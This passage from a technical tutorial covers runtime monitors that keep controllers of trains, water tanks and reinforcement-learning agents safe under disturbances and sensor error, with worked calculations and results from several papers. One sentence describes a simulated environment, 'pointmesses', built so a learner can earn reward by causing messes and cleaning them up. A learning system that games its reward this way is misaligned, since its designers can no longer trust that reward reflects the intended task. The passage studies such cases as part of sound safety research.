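Engineers deliberately accept some mismatch because a simple model is easier to prove safe and faster to compute with. Mitsch and Platzer's water tank model, for example, ignores how the water level affects the flow. Other differences appear only during operation, when a part wears out or the surroundings change.

| Source | Example on the train | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
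| Simplified physics | The track slopes downhill | Acceleration depends only on the command |
| Actuator fault | The brakes are worn | Full braking gives v′ = −B |
| Disturbance | A gust pushes the train for a few seconds | Acceleration is constant during a cycle |
| Clock drift | The clock on board runs slow | A cycle lasts at most T |
| Other agents | The train ahead breaks down and the scheduler moves e closer | e stays fixed |

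Sensor errors can trigger the same alarms even when the motion itself is as modelled.

Some mismatches are harmless. Air resistance makes a braking train stop sooner, so a model that omits it overestimates the stopping distance. Other mismatches mean that the train needs more room than the model predicts. A downhill slope of 1 in 100 adds about 5 m to the 100 m that the train needs to stop from 20 m/s. If the clock runs 10% slow, a cycle measured as one second really lasts 1.11 seconds, and a train at 20 m/s needs 134.3 m ahead of it before it may accelerate, instead of 130.75 m.

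Assumptions about other agents are harder to get right, because the designers don't control those agents. The highway model in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* uses the worst case for both cars: the controlled car is guaranteed only a minimum braking rate, while the car in front may brake at its maximum rate at any time. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s and these rates are 5 and 8 m/s². The rear car needs 90 m to stop and the front car 56.25 m, so the gap must exceed 33.75 m even before allowing for reaction time. The model covers a single lane in which nobody reverses, so a car that cuts in from another lane still violates its assumptions.

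The same researchers found a mismatch between their model and the simulator they had written it for. In the written specification, the brake command always slows a moving car. But when the neural networks supplied with the simulator issued the brake command, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a second controller brought the car to that target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore sped up to 15 m/s when its network issued the brake command. The researchers trained new networks that set the acceleration directly.

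In early experiments, the simulated motion also differed from the model in most states, so a full model monitor would have switched off the action filter of justified speculative control nearly everywhere. The researchers replaced that monitor with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant. This check keeps the filter on but does not test whether the cars move as modelled.

### A correct alarm that comes too late

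Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, 100 m before e, and starts to brake. The state just satisfies the invariant, and the controller monitor accepts the decision. But the brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².

| After one second | Model | Real train |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 18 m/s | 18.4 m/s |
| Distance covered | 19 m | 19.2 m |
| Distance left | 81 m | 80.8 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 81 m | 105.8 m |

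The model monitor checks the speed and distance against its equations and raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but the fallback can't stop the train before e because it would apply brakes that are already fully on. The train crosses e at about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) and stops 25 m beyond it.

More frequent readings wouldn't have helped either. With these brakes the train needs 125 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it was already too late when braking began. If the train had had 130 m left at that point, it would have stopped in time with or without an alarm.

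An alarm is useful only if it leads to an action that changes the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026), a simulation study of robots controlled by neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements, therefore evaluates each monitor together with the intervention that follows it. In that study, whether a robot can recover depends on its current state, the available interventions and the time left. The train, for example, needs to brake at about 2.1 m/s² when it has 80.8 m left and is moving at 18.4 m/s. A separate emergency brake that adds 0.5 m/s² at once would stop it just before e.

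Some monitors do give enough warning. *Dual Stress* (2026) tests a monitor for vehicles that steer by repeatedly calculating the best short-term plan. The researchers reran 85 simulated scenarios in which the monitor had raised an alarm, this time with full braking from the alarm onward, and the vehicle avoided the collision in 82. They had not yet tested equally hard braking at times without an alarm, so some of this success may be due to braking in general rather than to the timing of the alarms. The monitor's signal also still met the study's criterion when the simulated vehicle differed from the controller's model.

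### Including the disturbance in the proof

Designers can avoid the late alarm by putting the expected deviation into the model before they prove it safe. One way is to let the real acceleration d take any value in an interval around the command a:

```
d := *; ?(a − Δ ≤ d ≤ a + Δ); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = d, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

Here d stays constant for the whole cycle. The differential inequality `a − Δ ≤ v′ ≤ a + Δ` also allows the acceleration to change during the cycle, as it would when the wheels slip and grip again.

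For the train, only weak braking is dangerous, so a one-sided bound is enough. Let Bmin be the weakest braking that the designers expect, here 1.6 m/s². While the brakes are on, v′ ≤ −Bmin. The stopping point must now be calculated with Bmin, and the proof that it never moves forward takes one line:

```
(x + v²/(2Bmin))′  =  v + v·v′/Bmin  ≤  v − v  =  0
```

The condition x + v²/(2Bmin) ≤ e is therefore an invariant for every braking rate of at least Bmin, even if the rate varies from moment to moment. The guard on acceleration changes in the same way:

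```
x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2Bmin) ≤ e
```

At 20 m/s, this raises the threshold for accelerating from 130.75 m to about 158.3 m. The train from the example would have begun to brake with at least 125 m left and stopped in time. However, a train with perfect brakes also has to keep the extra distance.

The model monitor has to allow for the disturbance too, although no sensor measures d directly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, solve this by asking whether any d in the interval explains the readings. If d is constant during the cycle, the speeds determine it, and the monitor can check the rest:

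```
a⁺ − Δ ≤ (v⁺ − v)/t⁺ ≤ a⁺ + Δ   ∧   x⁺ = x + (v + v⁺)t⁺/2
```

For the weak brakes, the first part gives d = −1.6 m/s², and the second gives the observed 19.2 m. With Δ = 0.4 m/s², the monitor accepts both and raises an alarm only if the brakes are even weaker. The 2018 paper proves that the invariant still holds after every accepted cycle, provided the safety proof covers the same disturbance.

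Mitsch and Platzer also simulated aircraft, water tank and train models with random actuator disturbance, in 100 runs of 50 cycles each. With exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. The simulated motion came from the hybrid programs, so this is evidence that the monitors work as intended, but not that real disturbances stay within the chosen bounds.

A model can include several disturbances at once. In the ideal water tank, the inflow f may be at most (m − x)/T, where x is the water level and m its maximum, so that the tank can't overflow within one cycle. Mitsch and Platzer extend this guard to:

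```
f ≤ (m − xs − u)(1 − c) / (dT)
```

The measured level xs may be wrong by up to u, the clock may run slow by up to a fraction c, and the real inflow may be up to d times the commanded one. Suppose the maximum level is 1, the measured level is 0.8 and a cycle lasts 2 seconds. The ideal guard permits an inflow of up to 0.1. With u = 0.02, c = 0.05 and d = 1.1, the limit falls to about 0.078. The model puts no limit on how fast the clock may run or how quickly the tank may drain, since neither can make the tank overflow.

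### The prediction monitor

A prediction monitor keeps the ideal model for the safety proof and adds a disturbed plant only to check the next cycle. Mitsch and Platzer recommend this separation because a disturbance is easier to handle in one cycle than in any number of repeated cycles. For the train, the disturbed plant and the monitor are:

```
Plantδ  ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v, a − δ ≤ v′ ≤ a + δ, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

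⟨Ctrl⟩ (Match ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ [Plantδ] Inv)
```

The diamond checks that the envelope permits the decision, as in the controller monitor. The box also requires the invariant to hold after every motion that could follow this decision, as long as the acceleration stays within δ of the command.

According to Mitsch and Platzer's theorem, if the invariant holds before the decision and the monitor accepts the decision, the invariant holds in every state the disturbed plant can reach in the coming cycle, including those between readings. So if the deviation was no larger than δ, the train still satisfies the invariant when the model monitor raises an alarm at the end of the cycle.

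With δ = 0.4 m/s², the worst case for braking is a rate of 1.6 m/s², so the monitor accepts braking if:

```
x + vT − (B − δ)T²/2 + (v − (B − δ)T)²/(2B) ≤ e
```

This version applies if the train does not stop within the cycle. At 20 m/s, the condition requires about 103.8 m. For acceleration, the worst case is 1.4 m/s², and the train needs 135.2 m. Mitsch and Platzer note that the box alone, without the controller, would also be a safe monitor. But such a monitor would not account for the train's chosen action, so it would require 135.2 m even when the train is braking.

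The theorem covers only one cycle. Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s with 104 m left before e, and the prediction monitor accepts braking. If the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², after one second the train is moving at 18.4 m/s with 84.8 m left. It still satisfies the invariant, because brakes of the modelled strength would stop it in 84.64 m. But the monitor now rejects even braking, for which it requires about 88.2 m, and the train has no better action left. If the brakes recover, the train stops 16 cm before e, but if they stay weak, it needs 105.8 m and passes e by 21 m.

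The missing piece is a fallback that preserves the invariant under the same disturbance:

```
Inv → [a := −B; Plantδ] Inv
```

This formula is false for the original invariant, as the example shows, but becomes valid if the invariant uses B − δ in place of B, the stopping condition for weak brakes from the previous remedy. The prediction monitor then accepts braking in every state that satisfies the invariant, so the train can keep braking until it stops. If the motor may also accelerate 0.4 m/s² harder than commanded, the threshold for accelerating at 20 m/s rises to 163.8 m.

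According to Platzer's slides, controller monitors provide safety in perfect environments and prediction monitors provide it in realistic ones. On the train, a prediction monitor provides safety beyond one cycle only with a fallback proved for the same conditions. A prediction monitor with the original invariant is enough for a disturbance that lasts at most one cycle, as long as the train regains some margin before the next disturbance.

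### The water tank simulation

In Mitsch and Platzer's water tank simulation, the controller monitor caught an unsafe command at t = 4. At t = 14, the model monitor detected a disturbance that the controller monitor would have missed, because the commanded flow was correct. By then the water level had followed x′ = f + 1/20 instead of x′ = f for a whole two-second cycle, which raised it by an extra 0.1, a tenth of the maximum level of 1.

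The fallback then drained the tank in time because the disturbance was small. A prediction monitor would not have had to rely on that. For a disturbance of up to 1/20 in either direction, it accepts an inflow only if:

```
f ≤ (m − x)/T − 1/20
```

At a level of 0.9, the controller monitor permits an inflow of 0.05, which would fill the tank to the top, at level 1, in two seconds. With the disturbance, the level would reach 1.1. The prediction monitor permits no inflow at 0.9, so the water rises to 1 at most.

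The tank also has a fallback, which the train lacked. Draining at any rate above 1/20 lowers the level despite the disturbance, even from a full tank. There is therefore always an action that the prediction monitor accepts, so the one-cycle guarantee extends to any number of cycles.

### Between two readings

Suppose the valves are closed and two readings, taken 2 seconds apart, both give a level of 0.9. Both fit the model exactly, but the water could have risen above 1 and fallen back between them. If we know only that the level changes by at most 1 per second, it could have reached 1.9. If we also know that the disturbance changes the level by at most 1/20 per second, it reached at most 0.95.

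More frequent readings shrink the gap but don't remove the need for a bound on the rate of change. With readings every 0.1 seconds and a limit of 1 per second, the peak is again 0.95. With no limit on the rate, the level could still have reached any value between readings. Mitsch and Platzer trace this to an earlier result on hybrid systems, which showed that evaluating a motion at individual points can't establish which states it reaches, and that even an approximation with a guaranteed error requires a bound on the rates of change.

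Sometimes the bound is a simple physical fact. A train that never reverses can't pass e and come back between two readings, so if the later reading puts it before e, it was before e the whole time. That fact doesn't guarantee the train will stay before e in the next cycle, because its future position depends on its acceleration. If the brakes could fail completely at any moment, no monitor or fallback that relies on them could guarantee a stop.

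### Choosing the bound and checking it

The bound is a claim about the physical machine, so KeYmaera X can't prove it. For the train's brakes, engineers would have to derive a minimum braking force from the manufacturer's tolerances and from tests with a heavy load, on wet rails and on the line's steepest slope. Tests give a range of measured values but don't establish a hard limit. If the brakes fall below the assumed minimum in one stop out of 10,000, the theorem doesn't cover that stop.

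A more cautious bound costs distance on every journey:

| Weakest braking assumed | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Distance needed to accelerate at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 100 m | 130.75 m |
| 1.8 m/s² | 111.1 m | 143 m |
| 1.6 m/s² | 125 m | 158.3 m |
| 1.2 m/s² | 166.7 m | 204.3 m |

The model monitor checks part of the bound during the journey by raising an alarm when no deviation within the bound can explain the readings. It can refute the bound but can't confirm that it will hold in the future. The readings also provide no evidence about equipment that isn't in use, such as the brakes of a train that has only accelerated since departure. A short braking test early in the journey could reveal a fault while there is still plenty of track, and the measurements could also narrow the bound.

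There seem to be no published figures on how often a model monitor derived with ModelPlex raises alarms on real hardware. The closest recent measurements come from other kinds of safeguard. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tests a filter that corrects a human operator's commands to keep a real robot's tool away from the wrong parts of an electrical panel. The filter changed the command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles in one arrangement of the equipment and 26.78% in another. These changes correspond to a controller monitor rejecting commands, not to a model monitor detecting a mismatch between the plant and the model. The rates also depend on how long the tool spent near the boundary, so they are a poor guide to other tasks.

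On the same robot, filtering and sending a command took about 5.6 milliseconds on average, well within the 20-millisecond control period, but the longest case took 22.2 milliseconds. A proof with its upper limit T set to the nominal 20 milliseconds would not have covered a cycle that ran past that limit because of such a delay. The designers would have to choose a larger T, with some margin above the longest measured delay.

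## From sensor readings and images to the variables of the proof

The train's safety proof is about its true position and speed, but the software only has measurements of them. Suppose the position reading may be off by up to 5 m and the speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s. The measured speed is 20 m/s and the measured distance to e is 131 m, which is just enough for the guard to allow acceleration. In the worst case, the train is actually moving at 20.5 m/s with 126 m left. If it accelerates for one second, it covers 21 m, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 115.6 m to stop. Only 105 m remain, so it passes e by over 10 m, even though both sensors worked within their specifications.

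### A guard for every possible true state

To prevent this, the guard has to hold for every true state that could have produced the readings. Let x̂ and v̂ be the readings, and Δx and Δv their largest errors. More speed or a position closer to e always makes stopping harder, so it is enough to check the worst combination:

```
x̂ + Δx + (v̂ + Δv)T + AT²/2 + (v̂ + Δv + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e
```

At a measured 20 m/s, this raises the threshold for accelerating from 130.75 m to about 141.6 m. The position error adds 5 m and the speed error adds 5.8 m. At 40 m/s, the same speed error alone would add 10.8 m, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

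The invariant stays the same because it concerns the true values. Braking still needs no guard, since it does not change the true stopping point, whatever the sensor readings are. But at the start of the journey, the software must allow for measurement errors when it checks the stopping condition. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, the distance reading must be at least 110.1 m instead of 100 m.

### Whether any true motion explains the readings

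The model monitor needs a different treatment. If it required every possible true state to match the next reading, it would reject almost everything. Mitsch and Platzer instead have it check whether at least one true motion explains both readings:

```
∃x ∃v ( |x − x̂| ≤ Δx  ∧  |v − v̂| ≤ Δv  ∧  ⟨Ctrl; Plant; Measure⟩ ReadingsMatch )
```

Measure produces new readings within the allowed errors of the true values. ReadingsMatch compares these with the actual new readings and also checks the chosen action and the clock, but it does not constrain the true values.

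The software can't evaluate this formula directly because it doesn't know x and v. Quantifier elimination removes them before the journey. For the speed, the step is:

```
∃v ( |v − v̂| ≤ Δv  ∧  |v + a⁺t⁺ − v̂⁺| ≤ Δv )   ↔   |v̂⁺ − v̂ − a⁺t⁺| ≤ 2Δv
```

The right-hand side contains only known quantities. After one second of braking from a measured 20 m/s, the monitor accepts any speed reading from 17 to 19 m/s. The allowance is twice the sensor error because the first reading may be wrong in one direction and the second in the other.

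For larger models, Mitsch and Platzer first split the formula at each "or" and move every part that doesn't mention an unknown value outside the quantifier's scope. This leaves the solver several small problems instead of one large one. Their monitor for a train control system with uncertain sensors had 206 operators. For a robot avoiding obstacles, the simplification reached its two-minute limit and left a monitor with 10,980 operators.

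Uncertain sensors also make the monitor's verdicts less reliable. In Mitsch and Platzer's simulations, the train monitor accepted no faulty steps but rejected about 2% of the good ones. The water tank monitor rejected about 7% of the good steps, and about 6% of the steps it accepted were faulty.

### Errors that accumulate over several cycles

A monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss a large fault. Suppose the train's brakes deliver only 1 m/s², half their modelled strength, and the speed readings are exact. From 20 m/s, the readings fall to 19, 18 and 17 m/s, while the model predicts a drop of 2 m/s each second. Each drop differs from the prediction by 1 m/s, exactly the allowance, so the monitor never raises an alarm about the speed.

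Each pair has an explanation, but the explanations contradict each other because the first requires a true speed of 18.5 m/s after one second and the second requires 19.5 m/s at the same moment. Mitsch and Platzer show that over n cycles the true value can drift up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction without triggering an alarm. With a speed error of 0.5 m/s, the drift can reach 11 m/s after ten cycles.

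Their theorem for this monitor still guarantees the invariant, but only if, after every cycle, the invariant holds for all true values compatible with the new reading, whatever that reading is. Neither the guard at 141.6 m nor braking ensures this. A train that has stopped exactly at e may get a reading 5 m past e, which is also compatible with a true position 10 m past e.

The monitor can rule out such a position if it remembers the earlier readings. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a rolling state estimator, which keeps a range of possible true values. In each cycle, it moves the range as the model predicts and removes the values that the new reading excludes. With the half-strength brakes, it works as follows:

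| Time | Speed reading | Speeds the reading allows | Speeds the earlier range allows | Speeds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 19.5 to 20.5 m/s | – | 19.5 to 20.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 19 m/s | 18.5 to 19.5 m/s | 17.5 to 18.5 m/s | 18.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 18 m/s | 17.5 to 18.5 m/s | 16.5 m/s | none |

After two seconds, no true speed fits all the readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. The software needs to store only the two ends of the range, not the full history of readings.

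The estimator also helps when the brakes work. If the readings are 20 and then 18.4 m/s, the true speed must lie between 17.9 and 18.5 m/s. The guard can then use 18.5 m/s as the worst case instead of 18.9, so the train keeps less distance in reserve.

A second theorem covers the monitor with the estimator. It guarantees that the true values satisfy the invariant if the invariant holds for the whole range at the start, the range never gets wider, the monitor accepts the readings, and the controller preserves the invariant for every value in the range.

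Both theorems assume that sensor errors never exceed their stated bounds. Mitsch and Platzer suggest sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers. Some faults can only be detected with another sensor. For example, if the position reading has been 50 m too far back since departure, the distances between readings are still right, so the motion fits the model and neither monitor raises an alarm. The train then stops up to 50 m too late.

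### Learning from images with a monitor in between

When the sensor is a camera, software has to work out from the image where the relevant objects are. Verifiably safe reinforcement learning (VSRL), the method in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, uses an object detector for this. The detector is a neural network that estimates, for each point of a reduced image, the probability that an object of a given kind is centred there. It reports an object where this probability is a local peak of at least 0.5.

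The researchers trained the detector before reinforcement learning began, using one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background. They made the training images by pasting the objects onto the background in different places and orientations.

The learner proposes an action from the whole image. A controller monitor derived from a proof in differential dynamic logic then checks the action against the detected positions. If the monitor rejects the action, the software picks a permitted one at random. Justified speculative control instead offers the learner only permitted actions. VSRL uses random replacements because unpredictable results should teach the learner to avoid forbidden actions, whereas a fixed replacement would make a forbidden action equivalent to a permitted one.

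Because the policy sees the whole image, it can learn from things that the monitor ignores. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) tests a similar system, FOSSIL, on the Atari game Road Runner, where the player earns reward by collecting bird seed and has to avoid a car and a coyote. The policy can learn to collect the seed without a detector for it, because only the car and the coyote matter for safety. The paper also reports that penalising the learner whenever the monitor rejected an action lowered the learner's performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states.

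The safety model can include a bound on the detector's error. Applied to the train, with ε as the largest error in the distance to e, the guard for any acceleration a is:

```
2B(e − x̂ − ε)  ≥  v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)
```

This is the earlier guard with ε subtracted from the distance. It allows for an error in position but not in speed, and VSRL's formal definition of the detector's output covers only positions. A speed calculated from the train's positions in two images taken a second apart, each position off by up to 5 m, could be wrong by 10 m/s.

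### Results in four simulated environments

The researchers compared VSRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. VSRL used the same algorithm with the monitor added. There were four simulated environments:

- In XO, the learner collects X symbols and avoids O symbols.
- In the cruise control environment, a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
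- In goal finding, a robot has to reach a target, and hitting an obstacle ends the run.
- In the fourth, called pointmesses, a robot cleans up messes. Hitting an obstacle removes it but creates new messes, so a learner can earn reward by causing messes and then cleaning them up.

The table gives medians over at least four repetitions. Unsafe actions are totals for the whole of training.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
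|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The monitor reduced reward little or not at all, and in cruise control the reward was much higher with it. But in goal finding and pointmesses, both learners struggled with the task itself, so their similar rewards are weak evidence of how much the monitor would reduce a competent policy's reward. Pointmesses was designed to give the learner an incentive to cheat, but PPO ended with slightly less reward than VSRL despite taking thousands of unsafe actions.

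The zeros show that the detector was accurate enough for these environments. The test was easy because the objects had a constant size and the researchers had trained the detector on pictures of the same objects. Images from a camera on a real train can contain fog, glare and objects that were not in the training pictures.

### What the proof assumes about the detector

VSRL's safety theorem establishes that the detected positions are safe. This guarantee extends to the true positions only if the safety condition includes a margin of ε and the detector's error never exceeds ε, which the proof does not establish.

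The 2020 preprint of *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* calls its assumptions "mild", but the version published in 2021 calls the bound on detection errors "strong". According to the researchers, there was then no method for verifying that an object detector has such a bound, and no convincing evidence that the bound covers all the ways in which detectors fail.

The proof also assumes that the detected positions move as the model allows. A detector can violate this assumption while staying within its error bound. If it places a stationary obstacle 1 m too far left in one image and 1 m too far right in the next, the obstacle seems to have moved 2 m. VSRL has no model monitor that would flag this. Mitsch and Platzer's method would accept the apparent movement if the model included a measurement error of 1 m.

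*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) likewise separates perception from the rest of the system. The controller and the physical dynamics form one group, which established methods can analyse, and the camera and the neural network that interprets its images form another, which is hard to analyse precisely. A proof about the first group can then rely on an explicit assumption about the second, though that assumption still needs its own evidence.

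### When the detector misses an object

A monitor fails more completely when the detector misses an object than when it reports an inaccurate position. Suppose an obstacle lies on the track 150 m ahead of a train moving at 20 m/s, and the track is otherwise free for a kilometre. If the detector reported the obstacle accurately, the monitor would allow at most one more second of acceleration, and the train would stop in time. But the detector gives the obstacle a probability of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the obstacle is left out of the monitor's input.

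The learner accelerates for three seconds. The controller monitor correctly accepts each decision because the guard holds for the positions it received. A model monitor would also accept, because the train moves exactly as modelled. The detector then finds the obstacle, but the train is moving at 23 m/s with 85.5 m left and needs 132.25 m to stop. The fallback brakes fully, but the train still hits the obstacle at about 13.7 m/s (49 km/h).

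A larger ε would not have helped. It adds a margin around each reported position, and here there was no reported position.

Fulton and colleagues suggest that engineers could specify some properties of a vision system without defining what it means to see correctly in general. These include object permanence (objects do not vanish from one image to the next), physical plausibility, and insensitivity to certain changes in rotation and lighting. Checking for object permanence could reveal when the detector loses an obstacle it had detected, but not when it has missed the obstacle from the start.

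Such properties are also difficult to prove with the tools that Fulton and colleagues describe. Tools for neural networks can handle images but not how classifications should change over time. Tools for hybrid systems can handle time, but engineers typically use them on models with perhaps 10 to 15 differential equations, and an image has far more pixels than that.

As with the train's brakes, tests can't establish a strict bound. If a detector stays within its bound in 99.99% of images and processes ten images per second, it exceeds the bound about once every 17 minutes on average. A single error may do no harm if the detector is within its bound again on the next image, but errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hides an obstacle in one image, such as fog or a low sun, usually hides it in the next.

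## Updating the verified model while the system runs

A train whose safety proof allows for weak brakes keeps extra distance on every journey, even if its own brakes are good. But its speed readings during braking provide evidence of how strong the brakes are. Two methods use such evidence to relax the envelope during operation while ensuring that a proof still covers it. Model update learning starts with a list of models and discards those that the readings contradict. Adaptive shielding starts with one model that has unknown parameters and uses noisy measurements to narrow their possible range.

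### Several candidate models, each with its own proof

Fulton and Platzer introduced model update learning in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. For the train, engineers could prove three candidate models, in which full braking delivers 2.0, 1.6 or 1.2 m/s². Each candidate has its own controller monitor CM and model monitor MM. In every control cycle, the software updates the set M of remaining candidates and then filters the actions:

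```
M        :=  {m ∈ M | MM of m accepts (prev, last, curr)}
allowed  :=  {a ∈ Actions | CM of m permits a in curr, for every m ∈ M}
u        :=  choose(allowed)
```

At 20 m/s, the three candidates require the train to be at least 130.75 m, 158.3 m and 204.3 m before e to accelerate. The train must satisfy all three, so it needs 204.3 m. It then brakes for one second and slows to 18.4 m/s. The candidates predicted 18, 18.4 and 18.8 m/s, so only the middle one remains, and the threshold at 20 m/s drops to 158.3 m.

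The formal definition has three rules. In every state, there must be at least one action that all candidates remaining in M permit. The learner must choose such an action. A candidate that fits the latest motion must stay in M. The software can safely keep candidates that do not fit, but they would restrict the learner unnecessarily.

The rule about available actions must be checked separately because the proofs for the individual candidates do not imply it. For example, an approaching aircraft may climb under one candidate and descend under another. Each candidate has a safe response, but there may be no response that is safe under both. This problem does not arise for the train because every candidate permits braking.

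### Changing a model together with its proof

The candidate models can come from verification-preserving model updates. Such an update takes a formula and the tactic that proves it, and returns a changed formula and a tactic that proves it. Engineers would usually run these updates before operation, since changing models and proofs takes a lot of computation.

Fulton and Platzer describe five updates:

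- One detects which symbols are parameters and replaces them with measured values.
- Another replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations and proves that these are still bounds.
- A third adds a disturbance to the differential equations and adjusts the guards and the proof to match.
- A fourth makes a stationary obstacle move, for example in a circle, and requires the robot to stay clear of the whole circle.
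- The last needs no initial model. It searches for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, then computes a controller and a safety proof for them.

The method can use data to propose differential equations, but it must derive the guards from those equations by proof. If the equations describe the physics incorrectly, the proof can be valid and still not apply to the real system, so the method keeps several candidate models.

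### Why one accurate candidate is enough

The safety theorem assumes that one candidate is accurate, just as justified speculative control assumes its single model is accurate. Under that assumption, every state the learner reaches is safe, even if nobody knows which candidate is accurate. The accurate candidate stays in M because its model monitor accepts every motion the candidate can produce. While it is there, the learner can only choose actions from its envelope, and its safety proof covers those actions.

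The induction in the preprint has a gap. It carries over from one cycle to the next only that the state is safe and that the accurate candidate is still in M. As in the proof for a single model, safety alone is too weak, so the induction has to carry over the accurate candidate's loop invariant instead. This means the journey must start in a state that satisfies that candidate's Init. Since nobody knows which candidate is accurate, the starting state should satisfy every candidate's Init, which requires 166.7 m at 20 m/s.

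The models must also account for sensor error. Otherwise, a speed reading of 18.41 m/s instead of 18.4 would rule out all three candidates, including the accurate one.

### Safe experiments that tell the candidates apart

A learner that only accelerates does not test its brakes, so it would have to assume they are the weakest possible until it first had to slow down.

An active version of the algorithm therefore looks for actions whose predicted results differ between candidates. In each cycle, it chooses such an action with a set probability, provided all remaining candidates permit one. If every state offers a permitted action that would expose a particular false candidate, the probability that this candidate is still in M tends to zero. If this holds for every false candidate, only the accurate one remains in the end. For the train, braking is such an action while the train is moving,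 though each test takes some time.

Without that condition, a controller can use up its only experiment without identifying the correct model. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, a controller may set a quantity x to 0 or 1 once, at the start. Three candidate models give the rate at which x then changes as 0, 5 and x. If the true rate is x and the controller chooses 0, x stays at 0. This rules out the rate 5 but not the rate 0, and the controller cannot try again. Choosing 1 would have distinguished all three models, because they would have predicted initial rates of 0, 5 and 1.

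### Experimental results

Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor p multiplies the commanded acceleration. The factor changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, model update learning had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204 and collected much less reward. The comparison favours model update learning because its candidate models were meant to include the true one, whereas justified speculative control used a single model that did not fit.

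In another test, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The software restored the full set of candidates at the start of each subtask. This is safe if every state where one subtask can end is a safe starting state for the next. The paper gives no crash or reward figures for this test. In both tests, the monitors were translated into Python by hand, so the proofs did not cover the code that ran.

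### When no candidate is accurate

If the train's brakes deliver 1.4 m/s², then after one second of braking from 20 m/s the train is moving at 18.6 m/s, which contradicts all three candidates. M is now empty, so the condition "for every m ∈ M" is trivially true, and the published algorithm permits every action, including acceleration. This is the same freedom as in speculation, but it is permanent because no rule returns a candidate to M.

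Here the algorithm removes the filter even though the most cautious candidate would have kept the train safe. The train had at least 166.7 m left when it began to brake and needs only 142.9 m to stop. Designers should therefore add a rule that the fallback takes over when M is empty. Even this rule fails if the brakes are weaker than in every candidate. At 1.0 m/s², the train needs 200 m to stop, so if it began braking with 166.7 m left, it would pass e by 33 m.

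A candidate that allows any braking rate from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s² would cover all these cases, but the software has to narrow that range to use the readings. No reading within the range could contradict the candidate, so without narrowing it would stay in M unchanged, and the train would always have to brake early enough for the weakest brakes.

### One proof for all values of the unknown parameters

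Adaptive shielding, the method of Feng and colleagues, does this with one proof that covers every value of the unknown parameters. In their train specification, the controller commands an acceleration u between −B and A, and the train actually accelerates at θu + φ. The factor θ describes how strongly the train responds, and φ is a constant push, for instance from a slope. The software knows neither value, only bounds on them:

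```
Bounds  ≡  θlo ≤ θ ≤ θhi  ∧  φ ≤ φhi
Plant   ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = θu + φ, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
b       =  θlo·B − φhi
Inv     ≡  b > 0  ∧  x + v²/(2b) ≤ e
Guard   ≡  x + vT + wT²/2 + (v + wT)²/(2b) ≤ e,   where w = θhi·u + φhi
```

Here b is the braking rate the train can count on, which combines the weakest response to the brakes with the strongest forward push. The plant contains the true values θ and φ, but the controller may use only their bounds. These bounds are symbols in the proof, so the software can insert new numbers during the journey without a new proof.

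With θlo = 0.8 and φhi = 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 1.5 m/s², and the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s is 133.3 m. If measurements move these bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the rate rises to 1.85 m/s² and the distance falls to 108.1 m. If θhi also falls from 1.2 to 1.05, the threshold for full acceleration drops from 171.9 m to 140.9 m.

The guard above, reproduced as published, is wrong for partial braking. When u is negative, θhi·u overstates the braking. For example, with θ = 0.8, φ = 0.1 and the wider bounds, the guard permits u = −1 at 20 m/s with 140 m left, because the calculated distance needed is 138.5 m. In reality the train slows only to 19.3 m/s and has 120.4 m left, but needs 124.2 m to stop, so it passes e by almost 4 m. Using the larger of θlo·u and θhi·u corrects this, although a train that stops within the cycle needs a further case. The specification is an introductory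 example, not one of the four case studies for which the paper reports proofs. An attempt to prove it would have exposed the error, since the invariant is not preserved.

### Why tighter bounds may only enlarge the safe set

Feng and colleagues require the invariant to be monotone, which means that tightening a bound never makes a state that satisfies the invariant violate it. Otherwise, a better estimate received between two cycles could make the train violate the invariant without having moved. The induction would then fail, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the train has a safe action.

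The train's invariant is monotone because raising θlo or lowering φhi can only increase b. An invariant that used θhi·B as the braking rate would not be monotone, because lowering θhi would lengthen the assumed stopping distance. A train that had just enough room before the update would then have too little.

The other proof obligations are the same as for a model with known constants, except that they must hold for all parameter values within the bounds.

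### A proof for each inference step

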